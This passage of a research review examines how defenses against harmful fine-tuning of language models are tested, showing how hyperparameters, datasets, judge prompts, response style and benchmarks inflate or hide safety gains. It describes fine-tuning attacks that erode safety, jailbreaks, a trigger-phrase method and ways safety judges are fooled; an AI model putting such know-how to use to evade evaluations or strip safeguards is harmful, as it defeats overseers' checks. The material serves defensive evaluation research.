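| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, least harmful | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
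|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Science10k | 55.4 / 10.8 | 46.3 / 6.0 | 47.4 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

The least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint was safer but less accurate than ordinary LoRA for both Llama models on all four checkable tasks, with accuracy as much as 19 points lower. This comparison favors SafeLoRA because its checkpoint was chosen as the least harmful of 20 on the same questions used to report the result, while the LoRA checkpoint was chosen for accuracy.

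The comparison is fairer when both SafeLoRA and ordinary LoRA are chosen for accuracy. SafeLoRA then lowers harmfulness by an average of 4.7 points across the 16 combinations of model and task. Nearly all of this reduction comes from ARC, where the safety scores are least reliable. Without ARC, the average reduction is 0.7 points, and SafeLoRA is more harmful than ordinary LoRA in 5 of the remaining 12 combinations. SafeLoRA did make answers more coherent after training on ARC and BoolQ. This is useful, but a judge that scores incoherent answers as harmful will count it as a gain in safety.

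### The case for tuning by task performance

Papers on defenses would all use the same criterion if they chose settings by task performance, which is how people usually tune models. They would also avoid judging a defense on a half-trained model that nobody would deploy.

However, good task performance doesn't guarantee a usable model. Qwen3-4B answered 87% of ARC questions correctly after training that left some of its other answers incoherent. The rule also needs a task with checkable answers, which Alpaca lacks. If several settings give equal task performance but differ in safety, the rule doesn't determine which to use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also kept the learning rate at 0.0002, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if users tuned that setting too.

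### Weak baselines

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poor optimization settings. In their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, safety generally suffered less with lower learning rates, larger batches and gradients added up over several batches before each update. With better settings, the share of harmful prompts answered after training on Dolly fell from 16.0% to 4.6%. They trained for more epochs when learning was slow, and instruction-following scores stayed about the same.

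*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early report that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety, noted that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned on harmless examples selected for the damage they do, and found that harmfulness rose at learning rates above 0.00005 before leveling off.

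If a well-tuned undefended model is already fairly safe, a defense has little left to improve. Kim and colleagues propose a defense of their own, which keeps a running average of the weights during fine-tuning:

average after step *t* = η × (average after step *t* − 1) + (1 − η) × (weights at step *t*).

A value of η near 1 keeps the average close to the original model for longer. This lowered the share of harmful prompts answered to about 2.7%. Compared with the original settings, the gain is 13.3 points, but compared with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning, it is only 1.9. For a user who tunes carefully, the relevant quantity is

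*H*(undefended; *a*₁) − *H*(defended; *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the settings at which each model learns the task best.

The claim about poor settings has limits. The drop from 16.0% to 4.6% comes from a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any response without one as unsafe. Kim and colleagues could also see the safety scores for each setting, while a user who looks only at task performance might choose a less safe one. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found damage to Llama-2 even at the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, so unusually poor settings can't explain all of the damage.

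Many users also never tune hyperparameters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, the value recommended in the documentation for Unsloth, a fine-tuning library. This may be a reasonable default, since LoRA needs higher rates. But if most users keep a default that damages safety, a defense that helps at that setting is valuable, even if careful tuning would work as well. A paper should compare its defense with both the default setting and careful tuning.

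A similar problem arises when a paper averages over harmless and harmful data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, propose a defense that uses the same *V* as SafeLoRA but applies it during training, by penalizing changes to the weights that depart from that direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples with different shares of harmful data:

| Harmful share | Undefended (%) | SafeLoRA (%) | AsFT (%) | Gain from AsFT (points) |
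|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 13.6 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 40.8 |

The average gain from AsFT is 17.4 points, but a user with clean data would gain 0.8 points from it and might gain nothing from SafeLoRA. The average is more relevant to a provider that can't be sure what its customers upload.

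### Which data the user brings

The choice of harmless dataset can matter as much as the optimization settings. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, the model answered none of the harmful prompts, so no defense could have improved on that result. The model also followed instructions better than after training on Dolly.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models lose their safety faster when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues aligned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 base models themselves. They ranked 7,700 safety examples by how closely the model's internal representation of each one matched those of the fine-tuning examples. They then aligned separate models on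 the most similar examples, the least similar examples and a random selection, and fine-tuned each model.

The models aligned on the least similar data usually ended up safest. The paper's headline difference of up to 10.33 points comes from Llama-2-13B fine-tuned to summarize conversations from the SAMSum dataset. Its harmfulness score was 80.3% when it had been aligned on similar data and 70.0% when it had been aligned on dissimilar data. But the models aligned on similar data were already about six points more harmful on average before fine-tuning, so similarity may have affected the original alignment more than how well it survived fine-tuning.

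The result from Gemma-2-2B is stronger, because models that started about two points apart on average ended 20 points apart after the same summarization task, at 88.3% and 68.3%. But some differences on other models were only a few points, which a different seed might also produce. In one test on openly harmful data, the model aligned on dissimilar data did slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues observed the reverse pattern, with ORCA doing the least damage even though it resembled a public safety dataset more than Dolly or Alpaca did. They considered all three similarities too low to explain much, and the three datasets also differ in many other ways. Hsiung and colleagues provide better evidence about similarity itself because they kept the fine-tuning data fixed and changed only the safety data.

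The same experiments show how much the fine-tuning data can affect a comparison of defenses. Hsiung and colleagues tested two defenses that add safety examples to the user's data. SafeInstr adds ordinary ones. BEA adds examples that pair a secret phrase with safe answers, so that a provider can later insert the phrase to trigger safe behavior. These are the results for Llama-2-7B aligned on all 7,700 safety examples:

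| Fine-tuning data | Undefended (%) | Gain from SafeInstr (points) | Gain from BEA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests for lists, from Alpaca | 69.7 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 32.3 | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| SAMSum, 16,000 conversations | 29.7 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

BEA looks much better than SafeInstr on the full Alpaca data and about equal on SAMSum. The two results aren't fully comparable, because safety examples made up a larger share of the small dataset, but there were far fewer of them. Even so, if a paper used only one of these datasets, its conclusion about which defense is better could depend on which one it used.

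### A factorial study of replay

Replay means mixing a fixed set of safety examples into later fine-tuning. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of a method's components, to separate two ways that replay can work. The model can train on the written answers to the safety examples ("exposure"), or it can learn to match the word probabilities that the original model gave for those answers ("distillation").

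Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned on three tasks in a row: code completion, German summarization and science questions. The replay set had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmful" is the share of harmful requests answered, and "over-refusal" is the share of refusals among harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

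| Training | Mistral, harmful (%) | Mistral, over-refusal (%) | Llama, harmful (%) | Llama, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Exposure nearly eliminated harmful answers from Mistral, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation mostly preserved the original behavior, including Mistral's high rate of harmful answers. The effects were not additive, since exposure lowered Mistral's rate of harmful answers by 68.6 points on its own but by only 39.6 points when distillation was already in use.

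Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so an evaluator who checked only task performance would have missed the extra refusals. Evaluators who choose settings by task performance therefore need to test separately whether the model refuses harmless requests.

Ordinary fine-tuning had used fewer updates than replay, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran a version with the same number of updates and the same batches. The average share of harmful answers rose by at most 3.3 points for either model, far too little to explain the gains from replay.

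Task order affected the rate of harmful answers more than the seed did. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same three datasets, 19.6% of Llama's answers were harmful with one order and 52.1% with another. The standard deviation was 16.8 points across three orders, but only 2.5 across three seeds with the order fixed. Running five seeds with a single order would therefore have given a precise but misleading estimate of how much fine-tuning typically damages safety.

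SafeLoRA had mixed results in the same experiment. At a threshold of 0.5, it reduced Llama's harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral became slightly more harmful. In a separate test on Mistral with one task order and one seed, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered harmful answers from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. At 1.0, SafeLoRA replaces every change that fine-tuning made. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task performance after applying SafeLoRA, so the safer model may have lost much of what it had learned.

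## How the choice of judge and benchmark changes the result

A harmfulness score depends on the judge as well as the model. PATCHER's reported gain fell from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6 when its developers replaced the judge. The size of such effects depends on the judge's criteria, how often it is wrong, and whether it makes the same mistakes on both models being compared.

### Refusal, harmful content and usefulness

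Some judges check only whether the model refused, either by searching for stock refusal phrases or, like the SORRY-Bench judge, by labeling whether the model complied. Content classifiers such as Llama Guard check the response against a list of harm categories. The StrongREJECT judge also estimates how useful the answer would be to the person asking. If a model gives worthless instructions for breaking into a car, a refusal judge will count a safety failure, StrongREJECT will give a low score, and a content classifier may or may not flag the response.

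StrongREJECT combines three ratings: whether the model refused (0 or 1), how specific the answer was and how convincing it was (each from 1 to 5). The score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

Hossain and colleagues published separate ratings for refusal, specificity and convincingness from their attack search. After the malicious attacks, the standard Qwen3-4B refused 15% of the time, while the base version, which had less training, refused 9% of the time. The standard version's answers were also slightly less specific (4.60 against 4.76) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65). Combining these averages gives overall scores of 0.76 for the standard version and 0.84 for the base version. Refusals account for about two thirds of the difference. The rest comes from weaker answers, which a judge that only checks for refusals would miss.

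The best measure depends on the type of harm. A useless answer does little to help an adversary, but a company whose customer-service chatbot agrees to explain car theft has a problem even if the explanation is wrong.

The choice of judge can greatly change how many responses count as harmful. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) applied seven judges to 42,899 responses that four recent models gave to harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written as jailbreaks. Depending on the judge, between about 3% and 25% of the responses counted as harmful. A simple search for refusal phrases, included as a control, flagged about 75%.

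On a larger set of 563,216 responses, the seven judges had an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges that used the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions had an agreement score of only 0.03, yet both flagged 25.1% of responses on the smaller set. Two judges can therefore give the same overall harmfulness score while disagreeing about which responses are harmful.

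### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of the judge's instructions alone. Six models each gave one response to each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored every response with each of 12 prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. They differed in whether the judge assessed each claim in the response separately or the response as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

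The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. The average range across the six models was 13.4 points. Most of this variation came from rewording. Among prompts with the same structure and persona, the rate varied by up to 20.1 points for DeepSeek V3 and 10.8 on average. For example, DeepSeek V3's rate was 17.8% with a prompt that began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and 35.1% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

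DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. The models in between often changed places in the ranking.

A defense gain is a difference between two models, so the effect on differences matters more here than the effect on rankings. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5, the model with the second-highest rate under most prompts, gives some idea of it:

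| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 (%) | GLM-5 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, persona, version 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Separate claims, no persona, version 3 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 8.5 |
| Whole response, no persona, version 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| Whole response, persona, version 3 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 15.3 |

These rows include the smallest and largest differences among the 12 prompts. GLM-5 looked safer than DeepSeek V3 with every prompt, but its advantage ranged from 5 points to 15. If GLM-5 were a defended copy of DeepSeek V3, its developers could accurately report either gain, depending on which prompt they used.

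The wording of the judge's prompt probably matters less in most tests of fine-tuning defenses, because nearly all of the variation came from requests about copyrighted text. The measured rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points across judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could account for almost 10 of the roughly 12 points of variation in the six-model average. Zhang suggests that responses to these requests are hard to classify, for example when a model paraphrases a protected work. A benchmark about weapons or cybercrime should depend less on the judge's wording.

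The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge prompt is right. It also tested only one judge model thoroughly. A supplementary comparison used three judge models, but with different prompts for different models, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model.

### What judge error does to a defense gain

Let *p* be the true share of harmful responses (not the share of harmful training data, which papers also call *p*). Suppose the judge flags a share *t* of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The observed harmfulness score is then

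*t p* + *f* (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*) *p*.

If *t* and *f* are the same for both models, *f* cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

observed gain = (*t* − *f*) × true gain.

Equal errors therefore shrink the gain but can't reverse it as long as the judge is better than chance. If the judge performs at chance, *t* equals *f* and every defense appears to have no effect.

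Errors may well differ between the two models, because a defense can change how a model writes. In this invented example, 80% of the undefended model's responses are truly harmful and 60% of the defended model's, so the true gain is 0.20:

| Judge | Observed, undefended | Observed, defended | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 for both models | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
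| The same, but *t* = 0.6 for the defended model | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| The same, but *f* = 0.3 for the defended model | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the judge fails to flag many of the defended model's harmful answers because they are oddly written, so the gain looks more than twice as large as in the second row. In the last row, the judge labels harmless but odd answers as harmful, which halves the apparent gain.

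If *t*′ and *f*′ are the judge's rates on the defended model, and *p*′ is that model's true share of harmful responses, then

observed gain = (*t* − *f*) × true gain + (*t* − *t*′) *p*′ + (*f* − *f*′)(1 − *p*′).

The second term shows that extra misses distort the result most when the defended model is still very harmful. A judge that can't read the model's outputs can therefore overstate a defense's benefit most when the defense has failed. Running more seeds would not remove this bias, because it would appear in every run.

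### The effect of response style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured *t* and *f* for four widely used judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses with human labels. A language model then rewrote the responses in other styles while keeping the meaning. People who labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time, so any large change in the judges' results came from style.

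| Judge | *t*, original | *f*, original | A true gain of 0.20 appears as | *t*, story style | *f*, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The fourth column applies the formula for equal errors. Even in the original style, the choice among these judges would change the apparent gain by a factor of two.

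Rewriting the responses as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36. Suppose a defense only makes the model answer in that style, and 80% of responses are harmful with or without it. The classifier would report a harmful-response rate of 0.75 for the undefended model and 0.54 for the defended one, so the defense would appear to lower the rate by 0.21 without preventing any harm.

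Not every change of style had this effect. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate, and a formal news style lowered accuracy mainly for the HarmBench classifier. The sample is also small, so missing 18 of 50 harmful responses is consistent with a true miss rate from about 23% to 51%.

Apologies can also mislead judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. When the two were identical except for an apology at the start of one, most judges favored the one with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's responses raised its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, although one judge, Command R, penalized apologies.

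This is a concern for defenses because refusal training teaches models to apologize, and a damaged model may apologize and then answer anyway. However, papers on defenses usually score each response separately, so the effect may differ in size there.

Some judges also gave different verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the comparison at temperature 0. Up to 5.7% of verdicts changed, but most changes canceled out, so the overall share of wins moved by less than one percentage point. A consistent preference for apologies doesn't cancel out. A panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced the effect of apologies but didn't eliminate it.

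### An audit against human labels

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the largest check against human judgment in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open-weight models with five methods, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the responses. The labels ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and they counted 3 or higher as harmful.

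They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the models received the harmful requests without any jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had a probability of between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one.

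The title overstates the problem somewhat, because the labelers saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The same HarmBench classifier was right on 83% of the unfiltered examples that Eiras and colleagues used. The low accuracy measured in the audit therefore applies to the harder responses that one judge had flagged. Those responses still matter a great deal, because they make up a reported harmfulness score.

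Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of "harmful". The labelers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable information would sometimes disagree with them even when it applied its own definition correctly.

False alarms accumulate when an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tries is 63%. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

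That correction removes false alarms but not misses, so it does not fix a comparison of defenses when the judge's miss rate differs between models. In the invented example with *t* = 0.6 for the defended model, the corrected scores are 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36. The gain becomes 0.36, further from the true 0.20 than the uncorrected 0.34. To find the misses, someone must also label responses that the judge passed as safe.

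Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. This filtering makes a benchmark more reliable, but it may exclude subtle harms that a defense should prevent.

### Noise along the evaluation pipeline

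Beyer and colleagues trace errors through the choice of test prompts, the attack and the scoring. A small mistake at any of these stages can make a model look safer than it is. In one of their experiments, mishandling a single invisible space character reduced a jailbreak's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 91% to 63%. Papers also differ in how much of a response they give the judge, which can change the measured success rate.

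Their largest experiment compared the HarmBench classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on 5,269,564 responses from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT usually gave lower scores, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The difference between the judges varied a lot, reaching 24 percentage points for some models and 25 for some attacks. This variation can distort comparisons, whereas a constant difference would have little effect on them. The difference varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge makes equal errors on a defended model and its undefended original, which are also two versions of one model.

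That experiment had no human labels, but a smaller comparison did. In 2024, OpenAI researchers compared the safety of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that the automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a highly significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, which is not a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.38). The judge underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more.

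Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defense check the judge by hand on about 100 examples. That would catch large errors. If 60 of the 100 responses are truly harmful, the estimate of *t* has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.6 but not from 0.85.

They also present the case against worrying too much about flawed measures. Image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticized its standard metrics, and a small, noisy test can still reveal a large effect. This argument is reasonable for early research on a new method, but it offers little support for ranking two defenses whose scores differ by a few points.

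### The choice of benchmark

A benchmark supplies the test prompts and often a judge. Hossain and colleagues checked whether StrongREJECT, their main safety measure, gave similar results to three other measures. They applied eight attacks to six models and recorded how much each measure changed. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the 48 results in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

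| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviors | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap | Help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval | Violations of Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies | 0.54 |

These correlations show that the benchmarks measure something in common, but two benchmarks still often rank a pair of results in opposite orders. If the results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.71 put a random pair of results in the same order about 76% of the time. For a correlation of 0.54, the figure is about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

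Benchmarks could agree even less when they compare defenses. The 48 results include both harmless and malicious fine-tuning, and any reasonable benchmark should show that the malicious kind does more damage. Two defenses under the same attack may differ much less, which would make them harder to rank consistently. The correlation of 0.54 is also uncertain, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Because the correlations compare only rankings, two benchmarks could be perfectly correlated even if one showed twice the gain of the other.

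A benchmark can also favor a defense whose training resembles it. Beyer and colleagues cite R2D2, which was trained against a jailbreak that tries to make the model begin its answer with a set phrase. R2D2 resists other jailbreaks with the same aim fairly well, but it remains vulnerable to one that rewrites the request. A benchmark that contained only these phrase-based jailbreaks would make R2D2 look much safer than it is.

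Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP avoid judges altogether, but the re-tests of TAR showed that their results can depend on the prompt template.

### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Most of these judge studies concern prompts sent to unmodified models, and Schwinn and colleagues note that they did not cover defended models. Some of the problems they found may not arise after fine-tuning. For example, some jailbreaks add gibberish to the prompt, which can distort the response and cause judging errors. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples needs no such prompt and often complies plainly, so its answers may be easier to judge.

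Sensitivity to wording and style is more likely to carry over because it comes from the judge. Fine-tuning also changes a model's style by teaching it to write like its training data. The one-letter answers that Llama Guard often labeled unsafe are an extreme case of this. Defenses that work by making a model incoherent pose a similar problem. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges raise more false alarms on models defended with representation rerouting (RR) than on undefended ones, which would make RR's gain look smaller than it is.

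Searching over attack settings could add another bias, because a search that keeps the fine-tuned model the judge scores highest will tend to select models whose responses the judge overrates. Scoring the selected model with a different judge would reveal some of this bias.

Hossain and colleagues provide a little direct evidence from fine-tuned models. When they rescored their attacked models with the smaller StrongREJECT judge, CRL's average gain after the malicious attacks rose from zero to 0.06. The two judges are supposed to measure the same thing, so judges that define harm differently could easily differ by more.

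The PATCHER result also suggests that the judges differ in more than strictness. The undefended model's score was 58% to 74% lower under the other four judges than under the first. If PATCHER's score had fallen by the same proportion, the gain would have been 8 to 13 points rather than 3 to 6. Either the other judges also flagged some responses that the first judge labeled safe, or the judges' labels differed more for one model's responses than for the other's. Human labels would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

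The formula also shows that judge error is unlikely to explain very large gains. Suppose again that a defense does nothing, so 80% of responses are harmful with or without it. The largest style effect that Eiras and colleagues measured would produce an apparent gain of about 0.2, as large as many published gains. To produce an apparent gain of 0.6, a judge that caught 90% of the undefended model's harmful responses would have to catch fewer than 20% of the defended model's. Anyone who read a few dozen of those responses would notice the error.

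## Proposed standards for testing and reporting

After re-testing RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues made three recommendations. Developers should say whether a defense withstands ordinary fine-tuning, a limited set of attacks or anything an adversary might try. Anyone who claims a defense is secure against adversaries should test it with an adaptive attack built for that defense. Evaluators should repeat experiments with different seeds, use several safety metrics and test widely for lost ability. These recommendations contain no numbers, so two teams could follow them and still run very different tests.

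TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, allows 40 trials for each fine-tuning attack on each model and limits lost capability to 10%. That limit is a judgment call, and relaxing it to 20% made the attacked models more harmful, especially two of the smaller Qwen3 models. The protocol doesn't repeat seeds, and it measures each model only at the end of its run.

### The tamper resistance integral

*TamperTest* fills in the time between the start and end of an attack by measuring the model every 100 steps. Safety(*t*) is the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model gets wrong at step *t*, and Capability(*t*) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the average of their product over an attack of *T* steps:

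TRI = (1/*T*) ∫ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *T*.

The published formula omits the division by *T*, but the published scores, which range from 0.145 to 0.358, imply it. Because the formula multiplies safety by capability at each step, a model can't score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. A model that stays safe for 400 steps also scores higher than one that fails at step 50, a difference that testing only at the end of the attack would miss.

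The TRI can nevertheless give nearly the same score to opposite outcomes. In an invented example, an attack leaves one model answering 70% of the hazardous questions and 65% of the ordinary ones correctly, so the attack succeeds. A second model has a self-destruction defense, and the same attack reduces it to guessing among four options, so it answers about 25% of each set correctly and is useless to the adversary. If these results hold throughout the attack, the first model scores 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20 and the second 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19.

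Averaging also hides the point during an attack at which a defense fails. A model that scores 0.50 for the first half of an attack and 0.20 for the second gets the same TRI as one that scores 0.35 throughout. The published scores average over four attacks as well, although an adversary would use only the most effective one.

The published ranking is hard to interpret. Two undefended models, Phi-3-mini (0.358) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.334), ranked above all three defended ones. A small model may score well on this measure because it never learned much biology. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. It got about 92% of the hazardous questions wrong, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. A model defended with LAT scored 0.321 and the undefended comparison scored 0.316, but the first was a version of Llama 3 and the second was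 Llama 3.1.

*TamperTest* describes the TRI as stable across attack settings. Its test of training settings changed the batch size from 8 to 4 on one model, which moved the score by 0.022. That change is small compared with the full range of scores, but more than four times the 0.005 gap between third and fifth place. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions, which gives a TRI a standard error of up to about 0.03, although some of that error cancels when models are compared because they all answered the same questions. The TRI is a reasonable summary to print beside the safety and capability curves, but it can't replace them.

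### Combining the proposals

These proposals, together with ideas from multiverse analysis and jailbreak testing, cover most of what a good protocol needs. The evidence on fine-tuning defenses suggests some additions that are not explicit in any of the proposals.

| Step | Published proposal | Inference from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Qi and colleagues | Set limits on method, data and steps that a test could refute |
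| List and justify the choices before testing | Bell and colleagues; Linde and colleagues | Separate attacker choices from analyst choices |
| Search equally hard on both models | Hossain and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues | Try attacks designed for the defense on the undefended model too |
| Tune the defense without the final attacks | Hossain and colleagues | Hold back whole types of attack |
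| Repeat seeds | Qi and colleagues | Concentrate repeats on the settings that decide the result |
| Plot harm and capability against training length | Zloczower and colleagues; *TamperTest* | Measure early, then at doubling intervals |
| Re-score the same responses with several judges | Beyer and colleagues | Find the most harmful model separately for each judge |
| Report the worst case, the distribution and every failed setting | Qi and colleagues on the worst case; Linde and colleagues on failures | Re-score the most harmful model on fresh prompts |

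### Before the first attack

A test plan starts with the threat model. A developer might claim that no LoRA or full fine-tuning attack with at most 10,000 examples and 1,024 steps will raise the harmfulness score above 0.30 while the model keeps 90% of its capability. The evaluator then lists every choice the test involves, says whether an attacker or an analyst makes it, and gives a reason for each option.

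Publishing this plan before collecting results is called preregistration. An ordinary preregistration commits researchers to a single analysis, so Bell and colleagues suggest preregistering a whole multiverse of analyses. Linde and colleagues recommend a small set of well-justified combinations, ideally in a registered report. In that format, outside experts review the plan before the study begins and can reject options they consider unreasonable.

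Linde and colleagues also separately analyze any choices that change the research question. In tests of a defense, this applies to judges that define harm differently, because an average of their scores has no clear meaning.

An evaluator can't fully plan an adaptive attack in advance, because designing one requires studying the defense. The evaluation plan can still set a budget for such attacks and a rule for when to stop. An attack that succeeds within the threat model refutes the claim even if the evaluator didn't plan it. Dropping a planned attack or changing judges after seeing the scores is much harder to justify than adding an attack.

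The plan should also name the capability test. Hossain and colleagues looked at 28 cases in which an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%. The model also lost at least 10% on each of four other tests, covering instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming, in 79% to 89% of those cases. One general test is therefore usually enough to detect broad damage. But scores on a test of biology research skills didn't follow MMLU-Pro scores at all, so an evaluator worried about misuse of biology should measure those skills directly.

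### How many trials a search needs

Suppose that a share *q* of the possible attack settings would do serious damage. If the evaluator tries *k* settings at random, the chance that at least one of them belongs to that share is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

For *q* = 0.05 and *k* = 40, this chance is 87%. The same 40 trials have only a 33% chance of including a setting from the top 1%, and raising that chance to 95% would take 299 trials. TamperBench uses earlier results to choose later settings, so the formula is only a rough guide to how well its search works.

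The value of *q* depends on how the evaluator samples attack settings. Suppose a defense fails only at learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00002. If the search covers rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and samples them evenly on a logarithmic scale, as TamperBench does, about 10% of trials fall in that interval and 40 trials will almost certainly include at least one that does. If the search samples evenly on a linear scale, only 1% of trials fall there, and the chance that 40 trials include one drops to 33%.

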